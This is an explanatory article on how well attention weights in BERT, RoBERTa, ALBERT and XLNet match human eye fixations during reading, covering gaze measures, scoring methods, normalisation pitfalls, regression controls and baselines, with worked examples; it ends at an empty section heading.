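# How well attention heads in BERT-family models predict where readers look, layer by layer

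## Attention weights in BERT and eye fixations in human readers

When people read a passage of English, their eyes rest on some words, skip others and go back to a few. Psychologists treat this pattern as a trace of the reader's attention. BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, processes a passage by computing attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much each word contributes to the model's representation of every other word. Nobody designed these weights to imitate eye movements, but both patterns distribute a quantity over the words of a text, so researchers can compare them word by word. Most of the experiments that test whether the two agree in BERT date from 2020 to 2023, and work from 2025 has repeated some of them and added newer models.

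### From eye movements to a number per word

Readers' eyes move across text in rapid jumps called saccades. Between saccades, the eyes pause on one spot while the reader takes in words, and these pauses are called fixations. Heilbron, van Haren and colleagues (2023) note in *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* that some fixations last less than 100 milliseconds and others more than 400. Readers fixate some words several times and skip many others.

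An eye tracker uses an infrared camera to record where on the screen a reader is looking, and researchers must decide how to convert those coordinates into data about words. For *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*, Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018) recorded gaze position 500 times a second. Their software identified saccades using thresholds for speed (30 degrees of visual angle per second), acceleration and distance, and treated the periods between saccades as fixations. The team drew a box around each word, widened the boxes until neighbouring ones touched, and assigned each fixation to the word whose box contained it. They excluded fixations under 100 milliseconds, which probably have little to do with reading.

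Gaze duration is the time a reader spends on a word before the eyes first leave it. Total reading time adds up all fixations on the word, including later returns; some papers call it dwell time or total fixation time. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, also count rereadings as the number of separate visits to a word minus one. Say a reader stops on "treaty" for 220 milliseconds, moves on, and comes back twice, for 180 and 150 milliseconds. The word has a gaze duration of 220 milliseconds, a total reading time of 550 milliseconds and a rereading count of 2.

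Psychologists link gaze duration with early stages of processing and rereading with late ones. *Oculomotor Behavior of L2 Readers with Typologically Distant L1 Background* (2025) lists total reading time among the late measures, but that measure also includes the first reading. A model may therefore predict total reading time well by capturing either stage.

Gaze also fails to capture some of a reader's attention. In *Eye Gaze and Self-attention*, Bensemann, Peng and colleagues (2022) distinguish overt attention, which shows in eye movements, from covert attention, a shift of mental focus that eye tracking cannot record. Readers also pick up information about a word before looking directly at it, and Heilbron and colleagues found shorter gaze durations for words that could be partly identified this way. A skipped word has a total reading time of zero, but the reader may well have recognised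 it. Comparisons with BERT that treat zero reading time as no attention will therefore be wrong about some skipped words.

### What makes readers look longer

Readers look longer at words that are long, rare or hard to predict. These effects are so dependable that *Does diacritics‐based lexical disambiguation modulate word frequency, length, and predictability effects?* (2021) calls them benchmark findings, known in the field as the "big three". Drawing on earlier eye-tracking work, Zou and colleagues add that readers also fixate longer on words at the beginning of a line.

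Of the three, predictability is the hardest to measure. *Prediction in reading*, a 2024 review, traces the first demonstration to a pair of experiments by Susan Ehrlich and Keith Rayner. One experiment put the same word into two contexts, only one of which made it likely; the other put a likely and an unlikely word into the same context. Current work usually takes the probability from a language model and converts it into surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

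$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024) found, across several datasets and language models, that reading time mostly rises linearly with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. On that pattern, a drop in probability from 2% to 0.2% slows the reader about as much as a drop from 20% to 2%. If reading time were linear in raw probability, all words with a probability below about 2% would take nearly the same time to read, because their probabilities differ by less than two percentage points.

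Heilbron and colleagues divided up the variation in gaze duration in three large corpora, including GECO and Provo, which Bensemann and colleagues also used. Properties of the fixated word, such as its frequency, its class and where the eye landed on it, explained 2% to 8% of the variation beyond what the other groups of predictors could explain. Surprisal explained less than 1%. Both shares are small, partly because fixations vary so much from one moment to the next. Most comparisons with BERT average over readers first, which removes some of that noise.

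By contrast, a word's length and its distance from the previous fixation accounted for 94% of the explained variation in whether readers skipped it. Length therefore affects total reading time in two ways, because readers skip long words less often and look longer at the ones they fixate.

In *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025), the newest large dataset, a word's length, frequency and surprisal again affected the first fixation on it, its gaze duration and its total fixation time. The researchers recorded 360 native English speakers reading newspaper articles, about 2.6 million words in all, more than all earlier public English datasets of this kind combined. Half of the participants saw a question before each paragraph.

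### Tokens, layers and heads

BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In Zou and colleagues' example, "tokenization" becomes "token" and "ization". BERT then assigns each token a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base version, that encodes the token's identity and its position in the sequence.

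These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens by taking dot products, and turns the results into shares. With the queries stacked in a matrix $Q$ and the keys in a matrix $K$, the attention weights are

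$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector, 64 in BERT-base. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so that the shares are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the query of the first has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the three keys. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first weight would be above 0.999. Vaswani and colleagues added the scaling because a softmax that saturates like this gives the network almost no gradient to learn from.

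To produce its output for that token, the head then adds up the value vectors of all tokens, each multiplied by its weight. Researchers comparing attention with gaze generally skip this step and use the matrix $A$ itself.

For a text of $n$ tokens, $A$ is an $n \times n$ matrix. Row $i$ holds the weights that token $i$ gives to every token, including itself, and sums to 1. Column $j$ holds the weights that token $j$ receives from every token. A column can sum to almost anything between 0 and $n$, so columns are the natural place to look for words that attract attention from the whole text. A human reader produces one number per word and a head produces $n^2$ weights, so every experiment has to reduce the matrix, for example by averaging columns or selecting a single row.

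Each layer joins and mixes the outputs of its heads, then passes the result through a small network to the next layer. In the first layer, a token's vector contains only the token's identity and position. By the tenth, the vector for "bank" also contains information from "river", "water" and any other tokens that earlier heads drew on. A large weight on "bank" in a deep layer, one near the output, is therefore a weight on that mixture and only loosely on the word itself.

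### BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built a base model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads, and about 110 million parameters. A larger version has 24 layers of 16 heads each. In both, every token can attend to tokens on either side of it. BERT processes the whole text at once, while a reader on a first pass has not yet reached the end of the sentence. BERT also has no direct counterpart to a second look at a word, unless the deeper layers serve that function, a possibility Zou and colleagues tested.

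Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words from context. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and scores the model on recovering the originals. BERT also learns to tell whether one stretch of text followed another in the source. The pre-training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on a particular task, such as answering questions about a passage.

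BERT's input includes two special tokens alongside the text. The SEP token separates parts of the text, such as a passage and a question. The CLS token comes at the start, and an added output layer uses BERT's final representation of it to classify the text or choose an answer. The CLS token's row of attention weights is of special interest for such tasks because it shows how much each word feeds into that representation. Devlin and colleagues caution that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, so its row needs more careful interpretation in a model that has only been pre-trained.

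Two of BERT's descendants recur in the gaze experiments. One comes from *RoBERTa*, in which Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture but changed the training. They trained for longer, on about ten times as much text, hid a new selection of tokens each time the model saw a sentence, and dropped the task of judging whether one text followed another. They also increased the vocabulary from about 30,000 tokens to 50,000, so the two models can split the same word differently. Because BERT and RoBERTa have the same layout of layers and heads, that layout cannot explain any difference in how well they match human gaze.

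To save memory, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, used the same parameters in every layer, so the base model applies one layer twelve times. Together with a more compact vocabulary table, this cut the base model from 108 million parameters to 12 million. Attention weights can still differ between layers because each pass starts from the vectors the previous pass produced. Lan and colleagues measured how far a layer moves these vectors and found smaller, smoother steps than in BERT, though the steps did not shrink to zero even after 24 layers. ALBERT is therefore a useful test case for any claim that shallow layers resemble human readers because of what their particular parameters have learned.

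### Why anyone compares the two

Interest in comparing attention weights with eye fixations comes partly from a dispute over whether the weights rank words by importance. Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, recount two objections that Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace raised in 2019: attention weights do not always correlate strongly with gradient-based measures, which track how the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly, and quite different weights can lead to the same prediction. Defenders replied that an explanation can be plausible without matching the gradients, especially if the aim is to understand the model in general rather than to account for one output.

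Zou and colleagues attribute some of the confusion to the lack of a gold standard for how much each word contributes to a task. Human reading time is one candidate, but a model could weight words exactly as readers do and still base its answer on something else. A close match with gaze would therefore make attention weights a plausible measure of word importance without proving that the model's output depends on them.

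Other researchers want to know whether they can learn anything about human reading from these models. Mouratidi and Poesio ask whether transformers achieve their human-like performance through human-like processing or by some artificial means. Zou and colleagues accept that BERT's mechanism differs from the brain's and ask only whether a system trained to do well at a reading task ends up distributing its attention as people do when they perform the same task. Bensemann and colleagues have a practical motive. The computation that attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, and a model of eye movements that needs little computation might pick out in advance the words worth processing.

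In all of these projects, gaze and attention weights may agree only because both respond to the same text properties. Readers look longer at long, rare and surprising words. A head that only gave large weights to rare words would still correlate with reading time, as would a list of word frequencies. Pre-training probably also makes the model sensitive to predictability, since its task is to predict words. Tokenization further ties attention to word length. Zou and colleagues point out that long words tend to break into more tokens, so adding up the weights of a word's tokens gives long words higher totals even when the model spreads its attention evenly.

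Mouratidi and Poesio argue that a correlation between attention weights and fixations is not enough evidence of any deeper similarity, and that many studies have neglected this problem. The remedy is to put word length, frequency, surprisal and position into a regression first, then test whether attention weights still improve the prediction. Position needs care because BERT receives only a sequence of tokens, with no information about where lines break on a reader's screen. Even a perfect model of this type could therefore reproduce the longer fixations at the start of a line only by accident.

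### The ZuCo corpus

Several of the experiments use the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus (ZuCo), which Hollenstein and colleagues released in 2018. The team recorded the eye movements and brain activity of twelve native English speakers, aged 22 to 54, as they read 1,107 sentences at their own pace across three tasks.

| Task | Material | Sentences | Questions | Mean time per sentence |
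|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reading | Film reviews | 400 | Rate the film, after 47 sentences | 5.5 s |
| Ordinary reading | Wikipedia biographies | 300 | Multiple choice on content, after 68 sentences | 7.2 s |
| Relation search | Wikipedia biographies | 407 | Is the relation present? After every sentence | 4.2 s |

In the relation search, participants knew beforehand what to look for, such as an award someone had won or an employer they had worked for. They read similar sentences much faster than in ordinary reading and skipped more words. Comparing the two tasks lets researchers check whether a model's attention resembles reading in general or reading with a goal. However, every participant did the ordinary reading in the first session and the relation search in the second, so practice may account for some of the gain in speed. Mouratidi and Poesio write that a comprehension question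 followed each sentence in the ordinary reading, but according to the corpus paper, questions followed only 68 of the 300 sentences, which left participants freer to read without a test in mind.

ZuCo has only twelve readers, and their speeds in ordinary reading varied widely, from an average of 4.1 seconds per sentence to 11.7. Hollenstein and colleagues chose to record many sentences rather than many people, and they advise testing any hypothesis about human reading drawn from the corpus on a larger group. Participants also saw one sentence at a time, which influences how people read, as *The ZuCo benchmark on cross-subject reading task classification* (2023) acknowledges. The corpus therefore has no record of readers going back to earlier paragraphs, for instance to check a name.

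## How attention is turned into a score per word and compared with gaze

To compare a head's matrix of attention weights with reading times, researchers must decide which weights to count, how to combine the pieces of a split word, how to treat sentences of different lengths, and which statistic to report. These decisions can reverse a result, even in a three-word sentence.

### Columns, the CLS row and the maximum

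BERT adds its two special tokens to the sentence "the treaty failed", which makes five tokens. Suppose one head produces the invented weights below.

| Weight given by | to CLS | to "the" | to "treaty" | to "failed" | to SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "treaty" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "failed" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
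| SEP | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Column mean | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Column maximum | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The column mean is the average weight a word receives from all tokens, and here "treaty" has the highest. Bensemann and colleagues use this score, as do Mouratidi and Poesio, who put reading instructions in front of each sentence and also count the attention from the instruction words. Averaging along the rows would give every word the same score, 0.20, because every row sums to 1.

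Zou and colleagues use only the CLS row, where "failed" scores highest at 0.40. This suits models fine-tuned to answer from the CLS vector better than models that have only been pre-trained. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined pre-trained BERT on passages of up to 128 tokens and found that the CLS token spreads its attention very broadly in the last layer. They report an entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as for an even split over about 49 tokens.

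The maximum is the largest weight a word receives from any single token. By this measure "the" scores highest, at 0.70, solely because of the weight it receives from "treaty". *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sood, Tannert and colleagues, 2020) used this method, according to Bensemann and colleagues, who tried both the maximum and the mean and kept the mean because it gave steadier results across datasets.

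Suppose a reader spends 60 milliseconds on "the", 300 on "treaty" and 240 on "failed". A Spearman correlation measures how closely two lists agree in order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For the same head, the column means have a correlation of 1 with these reading times, the CLS row 0.5 and the maxima −0.5.

A link as strong as 0.70 is realistic, since Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT-base that put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five that do the same with the next token. Column means can hide even a pattern this clear. If every token put all its attention on the token before it, nearly every column would contain exactly one weight of 1, so nearly all words would get the same score.

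Researchers can avoid this loss by keeping the matrix. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the attention weight from each word to each earlier word with how often readers' eyes jumped back from the later word to the earlier one. Its 148 sentences yielded 7,421 such pairs. The method suits the study of rereading, but it doesn't address how long a reader looks at a word.

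Combining heads raises a similar problem. Bensemann and colleagues and Mouratidi and Poesio average the heads in each layer, while Zou and colleagues keep all 144 separate. If one head gives three words 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. If the first head matched a reader's gaze perfectly, the average would hide it. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer tend to behave alike, so averaging loses less than this example suggests, but a layer average still can't show which head produced a match.

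### Special tokens and split words

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base goes to SEP. A token that occurs twice among 128 would get about 1/64 if attention were even. They suspect that a head attends to SEP when its function does not apply to the current word. In support of this, they found that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to SEP barely affect BERT's output. In layers 6 to 10, a score that included SEP would therefore mostly reflect how much attention was left for the actual words.

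Bensemann and colleagues included the attention that special tokens give to words, but dropped the special tokens' own scores and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. In the example, the column means of 0.18, 0.32 and 0.20 become 0.26, 0.46 and 0.29. Newer models similarly direct a lot of attention to the start of the text. Wu and colleagues removed that attention when they measured how much two related models differed in their attention, because it can obscure the differences between words.

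Clark and colleagues found that much of the attention in deep layers goes to full stops and commas. Eye-tracking data may count "failed." as a single word, so the weight of the full stop can end up in the score of the last word. Readers also tend to slow down at the end of a sentence, so attention and gaze could match there for reasons that have little to do with the word. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) leaves out the first and last item of every sentence to avoid such border effects.

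BERT's tokenizer also splits words, about 8% of them in Clark and colleagues' text. Researchers have joined the pieces in three ways.

| Rule | Pieces of 0.10 and 0.10 | Pieces of 0.30 and 0.02 | Followed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.32 | Clark and colleagues, Zou and colleagues, Wu and colleagues |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.16 | Bensemann and colleagues |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.30 | Brandl and colleagues, Mouratidi and Poesio |

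Summing the scores of a word's tokens keeps the total across words at 1 and counts all the attention the word receives. It also favours long words, because they are often split into several tokens. If a head gives equal scores of 0.25 to the four tokens "the", "token", "ization" and "failed", the word "tokenization" scores 0.50, twice as much as each of its neighbours.

Averaging removes this advantage, but it lowers the score of a word whose weight is mostly in one piece. Taking the maximum avoids that problem but brings back some of the length effect, because the largest of several varying weights is usually higher than a typical one. Averaging is the safest of the three methods for supporting a claim that attention resembles gaze for reasons other than word length.

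Methods also differ in how they handle the attention that split words give. Clark and colleagues and Wu and colleagues average the rows of a word's pieces, so each word gives a total of 1. Bensemann and colleagues average over all token rows, so a word split into three pieces has three times as much influence on the other words' scores as an unsplit word.

### Long and short sentences

Some readers are much slower than others, so many researchers convert each reader's time on each word into a share of that reader's total for the sentence before averaging over readers. Bensemann and colleagues do this, as do Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021) in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*. Attention scores are already shares, or become shares after rescaling.

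Combining words from different sentences into one list causes a problem. In a sentence of $n$ words, the average word gets $1/n$ of the reader's gaze and $1/n$ of the model's attention, so words in short sentences get high values for both, whatever the words are.

Suppose the human shares are 0.6 and 0.4 in a sentence of two words, and 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 in a sentence of five. The model spreads its attention evenly, with 0.5 for each word of the first sentence and 0.2 for each word of the second. Ranked from lowest to highest, the human values take ranks 1 to 7. The model's values are tied within each sentence, so the five words of the long sentence share rank 3 and the two words of the short one share rank 6.5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is

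$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{17.5}{28}} \approx 0.79$$

where 28 is the sum of squared deviations of the human ranks from their mean, and 17.5 is both the same sum for the model's ranks and the sum of the cross-products. A correlation of 0.79 would look like excellent agreement, but this model does not distinguish any word from any other word in its sentence.

Adding a one-word sentence, where both shares must be 1, raises the correlation to 0.87. Bensemann and colleagues removed one-word sentences because they inflated the results. They kept sentences of two or three words, which also inflate the results, but less.

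Hollenstein and Beinborn calculate a correlation within each sentence and then average over sentences. When they shuffled the model's scores 100 times, the average correlation was 0.00, as expected by chance. The drawback of this method is that correlations within short sentences are noisy. With three words and no ties, for example, a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The standard deviation of their correlations across sentences was about 0.22 in ZuCo and 0.39 in GECO, which has shorter sentences and consists of data from people reading an Agatha Christie novel.

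Another remedy is to multiply each share by the number of words in its sentence. In the example, this makes every model score 1, so no correlation remains. Even after adjusting for sentence length, pooled figures can differ a lot from those calculated sentence by sentence. Hollenstein and Beinborn found that word length correlated with human reading shares at 0.75 within ZuCo's sentences, but at only 0.47 when all words were pooled.

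Zou and colleagues use z-scores instead of shares. They subtract the passage mean from each word's value, then divide by the passage's standard deviation. Every passage then has a mean of zero for both attention and gaze, so its length can no longer create a correlation.

Brandl and colleagues calculated their correlations both ways on ZuCo and found small differences, with the per-sentence values usually slightly higher. However, their human score was average fixation time, which, unlike a share, does not shrink as a sentence gets longer, so half of the mechanism was probably missing. There is more reason to worry when both attention and gaze are expressed as shares. Bensemann and colleagues report that many of their correlations became much weaker when they normalised by paragraph instead of by sentence. They relate this to earlier findings that the match declines in longer texts, but some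 of the drop may be the $1/n$ effect fading. In *Every word counts*, Brandl and Hollenstein (2022) note that pooling words may have raised some of the correlations in their part-of-speech analysis.

### A correlation for one layer or a regression on all heads

Spearman correlation compares only how the words rank, so it doesn't require a linear relationship between attention and reading time, but it also ignores how far apart the values are. Suppose a reader's shares of reading time on three words are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A head with attention shares of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 correlates perfectly with these shares, and so does a head with 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005.

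Sood and colleagues compared whole distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For human shares $p$ and model shares $q$ it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence equals 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The two heads just described have divergences of 0.04 and 1.28. The choice of measure may matter less in practice than this suggests, since Hollenstein and Beinborn got similar results with both.

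Zou and colleagues fit a linear regression in which every head has its own weight:

$$T_w = b_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} b_{lh}\, a_{lh}(w) + \varepsilon_w$$

Here $T_w$ is the reading time of word $w$, averaged over the participants who answered the question correctly; $a_{lh}(w)$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to word $w$ in head $h$ of layer $l$; and $\varepsilon_w$ is the error. With 144 free coefficients $b_{lh}$, the regression can easily overfit. Given 1,000 words and 144 columns of random numbers, it would explain about 14% of the variation in the data used to fit it, equivalent to a correlation of 0.38.

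For this reason, Zou and colleagues use fivefold cross-validation. They fit the coefficients on four fifths of the data, predict reading times in the remaining fifth, and repeat until they have predicted all five parts. Predictive power is the correlation between predicted and actual reading times. Random numbers would have a predictive power of about zero.

Words from the same text resemble one another in topic and vocabulary, so a stricter test holds out whole texts. Wu and colleagues held out each of their five articles in turn and chose the best layer without using the held-out article. Choosing the best layer or head on the same data that produces the final score also fits noise. If a researcher chose the best of twelve unrelated heads with random weights for each 20-word sentence, the chosen heads would correlate with gaze at about 0.37 on average.

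The results of a regression on 144 heads and a correlation for one layer are not on the same scale. The regression estimates how much information about reading time all the heads contain together when they are weighted for the best fit, while the correlation measures how well a single score matches gaze without any fitting. Zou and colleagues also found that a plain average of all 144 heads in the fine-tuned models predicted reading times far less well than the weighted combination.

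Neither method is good at singling out a head. Suppose heads A and B have nearly the same weights and both match reading time. Each will have a high correlation with gaze, which says nothing about whether B contributes anything that A lacks. In a regression, the formulas $A$, $0.5A + 0.5B$ and $2A - B$ all make nearly the same predictions, and small accidents in the data decide which one comes out. A negative coefficient for B would then be meaningless. If two heads correlate at 0.95, the standard errors of their coefficients are about 3.2 times what they would be for unrelated heads:

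$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2}} \approx 3.2$$

Ridge regression, which Wu and colleagues use, adds a penalty for the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 1 for $A$, 0.5 for $0.5A + 0.5B$ and 5 for $2A - B$, so ridge gives the even split. This makes the coefficients stable, but the even split is a result of the penalty, not evidence that both heads matter equally.

Removing a head and measuring how much predictive power falls can understate that head's contribution, because a similar head can supply the same information. Heads in the same layer of BERT tend to behave alike, so conclusions about layers are safer than conclusions about individual heads, and a map of 144 regression coefficients, one per head, needs the most caution.

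### Controlling for text properties

Zou and colleagues first predict reading time from word length, frequency, surprisal and position alone. The position predictors include four measures of where a word appeared on the screen, such as its line number and its distance from the left edge. The researchers then subtract the prediction from the measured reading time and test whether attention weights can predict what is left.

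This procedure is strict. It credits word length with any variation in reading time that word length and attention could both explain, and it leaves a length component in the attention weights that no longer helps prediction. If a head's weights correlate at 0.8 with word length, its estimated effect on the leftover reading time is only $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, of what a regression on both word length and attention would give. With 144 heads the loss is smaller, because the regression can use one head to cancel the length component of another.

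Mouratidi and Poesio fit one regression with text properties only and another with attention added, then compare their errors on the held-out 20% of the data. The text properties they name are word length, frequency, surprisal and whether the word is a function word or a content word. The improvement from adding attention shows how much it predicts beyond these properties. Both procedures measure this contribution, but comparing two regressions does not shrink the effect of attention.

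Either way, the control removes only the effects of the properties it includes, and only the part of each effect that follows a straight line. For example, average reading times might be 50, 150, 220, 260 and 280 milliseconds for words of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 letters. They rise steeply at first, as they might if readers skip most short words, and then level off. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line leaves −28, 15, 28, 11 and −26 milliseconds, so medium-length words still have longer times than predicted. A head that attends most to medium-length words will predict these remaining differences, even though it adds no information beyond word length. Adding squared terms, or treating each length as a separate category, would fix this.

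Readers often keep processing a difficult word after their eyes have moved to the next one, an effect called spillover. In "the constitutional court met", some of the time spent on "court" is spent processing "constitutional". Attention weights can reflect this, because the vector for "court" contains information from its neighbours after the first layer, and some heads link adjacent words directly. A regression that controls only for the length and frequency of "court" will attribute the spillover to the attention weights. The usual solution is to add the properties of the previous word or two. Neither Zou and colleagues nor Mouratidi and Poesio list such terms.

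Sentence length should also be a control whenever both scores are shares. In the earlier two-sentence example, attention spread evenly across words explains 74% of the variation in the human shares. Controlling for word length and frequency would not remove this effect, because neither measures sentence length. Mouratidi and Poesio normalise reading measures and attention by sentence but do not list sentence length or position among their controls, so some of the improvement they attribute to attention could come from the $1/n$ effect.

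Surprisal is another weak point. Zou and colleagues compute it with GPT-2, which predicts each word from the words before it. Mouratidi and Poesio compute it with the model they are testing. For BERT, this normally means a probability that also depends on the words that follow. If this probability captures predictability less well, some of the effect of predictability could be mistaken for an effect of attention.

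### Baselines and ceilings

A correlation needs a lower and an upper point of comparison, and the easiest lower one is chance. Zou and colleagues shuffle the reading times within each passage 500 times and count how often the shuffled data give as high a correlation as the real data. But shuffling destroys every relation between words and reading times, including the effect of word length, so a score can beat chance by a wide margin just by tracking word length.

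A random-weights baseline is more demanding. It uses a model with the same layers, heads and tokenizer, but with random numbers in place of the learned weights. In Zou and colleagues' study, these models still had a predictive power of about 0.3. Several sources of information survive without training. Summing attention over the pieces of split words tends to give long words higher scores. The model also turns every occurrence of "the" into the same random vector, so a head will tend to treat "the" in a similar way each time. A regression on 144 heads can learn from its training data that this pattern goes with short reading times. Only the difference between a trained and an untrained model is evidence that training makes attention more like gaze.

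In their work on grammar, Clark and colleagues used a finer baseline that kept BERT's trained word and position vectors and randomised its other weights. A similar baseline for gaze would separate what BERT has learned about individual words from what its layers do with them in context.

The upper point of comparison depends on how far readers agree with each other. No model can match the average of a few readers perfectly, because that average contains their accidental pauses and skips. If two single readers correlate at $r$, the best possible correlation with the average of $k$ readers is

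$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

With $r = 0.3$, a perfect model would reach a correlation of about 0.83 with the average of the five readers in Sood and colleagues' second study, 0.91 with that of the twelve in ZuCo and 0.99 with that of the 84 in the Provo corpus. A model could therefore have a higher correlation in Provo than in ZuCo simply because Provo averages over more people.

ZuCo's participants read 48 of the sentences twice, once in ordinary reading and once while searching for a relation, and Brandl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of fixation times. This is a useful benchmark, but a model could exceed it, because the change of task and the noise in both sets lower the correlation, and a model's scores don't have that noise.

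Brandl and Hollenstein calculate a separate correlation for each reader and sentence instead of averaging first. For native speakers reading English, the average correlation with the first layer of a multilingual BERT is only 0.26. Among people reading in their native language, those who skipped more words matched the model less well (a correlation of −0.41 between skipping rate and match). Among people reading English as a second language, those with larger vocabularies also matched it less well. The match is therefore likely to be weaker for fast, skilled readers than for careful learners, even with the same model and text.

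## Two early tests of the final layer

Two early comparisons, from 2020 and 2021, left the impression that transformer attention and gaze have little in common. Both used attention weights from the model's last layer only.

### Film plots and three types of model

Sood and colleagues wanted to know whether models that distribute attention as people do also answer questions better. They started with a machine test of almost 15,000 multiple-choice questions about the plots of 408 films. From these plots they picked 32 passages of 200 to 250 words. Most of the older models in their study had answered wrongly on 16 of these passages and correctly on the other 16.

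Eighteen native English speakers read the hard passages. Sometimes they had the question and five possible answers in view, sometimes they had to write their own answer, and sometimes they had to answer from memory. Five other people read the easy passages, always with the question and answers in view. The comparison with the models used only readings where the question and answers were in view. The readers answered between 93% and 100% of the questions correctly.

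The older models were LSTMs, which read a text word by word and carry a running memory forward, and CNNs, which combine each word with its near neighbours. Both had an added attention stage that weighted the words of the plot by their relation to the question or a candidate answer. The newer model was XLNet, a relative of BERT that learned to predict words in shuffled order. Sood and colleagues used a version with 24 layers of 16 heads and fine-tuned it on the film questions. They trained many versions of each type and combined the answers of the nine best by vote.

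The researchers calculated a human score for each word by counting how often readers' gaze fell on it and dividing by the total for the passage. The LSTM and CNN models gave one attention weight per word directly. For XLNet, the researchers took the attention matrix of the last layer, kept the largest weight for each token and rescaled these weights to sum to 1. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average reader and the average model on each passage.

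| Model | Accuracy of the nine voting together | Correlation between divergence from gaze and number of correct versions |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 (not significant) |

The correlations in this table relate two numbers across the 32 passages, the divergence between model and reader and how many of the nine versions answered correctly. Divergence falls as attention gets closer to gaze, so a negative correlation means that the LSTM and CNN models did better on passages where their attention was closer to human gaze. The figures are easy to misread as word-by-word comparisons of attention with gaze. Bensemann and colleagues describe them as strong negative correlations between attention and the eye data. That would mean that the models gave the most weight to the words people looked at least, which Sood and colleagues did not find.

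For XLNet, the most accurate of the three, the similarity between its attention and human gaze was not significantly related to its accuracy. The average divergence from gaze was about 0.02 for all three types, but XLNet's was 0.003 higher than the LSTM's, a statistically significant difference. Sood and colleagues concluded that a model can do very well without attending as people do, and that researchers should not force every type of model to imitate human gaze.

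Both findings owe a lot to the choice of passages. XLNet answered nearly every question correctly, hard or easy, so there was hardly any variation in accuracy for the divergence to correlate with. Sood and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. For the LSTM and CNN, the choice had the opposite effect, because it guaranteed a wide spread between passages they could handle and passages they couldn't. Suppose all nine versions had answered every easy question and no hard one. If each easy passage also had a lower divergence than each hard one, the correlation over 32 passages would be

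$$-\sqrt{\frac{2048}{2728}} \approx -0.87$$

where 2728 is the sum of squared deviations of the ranks from 1 to 32, and 2048 is the same sum when the ranks are tied within each half. A single difference between the two sets of passages could therefore account for a correlation of −0.73. One such difference is that different people read them.

Bensemann and colleagues later tested whether XLNet's last layer resembles gaze at all by correlating the two word by word. The correlations were 0.43 and 0.33 when they normalised by sentence, but not significant when they normalised by paragraph. Sood and colleagues left open whether XLNet differed from readers because of its architecture or its pre-training on huge amounts of text, and they suggested looking at other pre-trained models, such as BERT.

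### The dispute over attention as explanation

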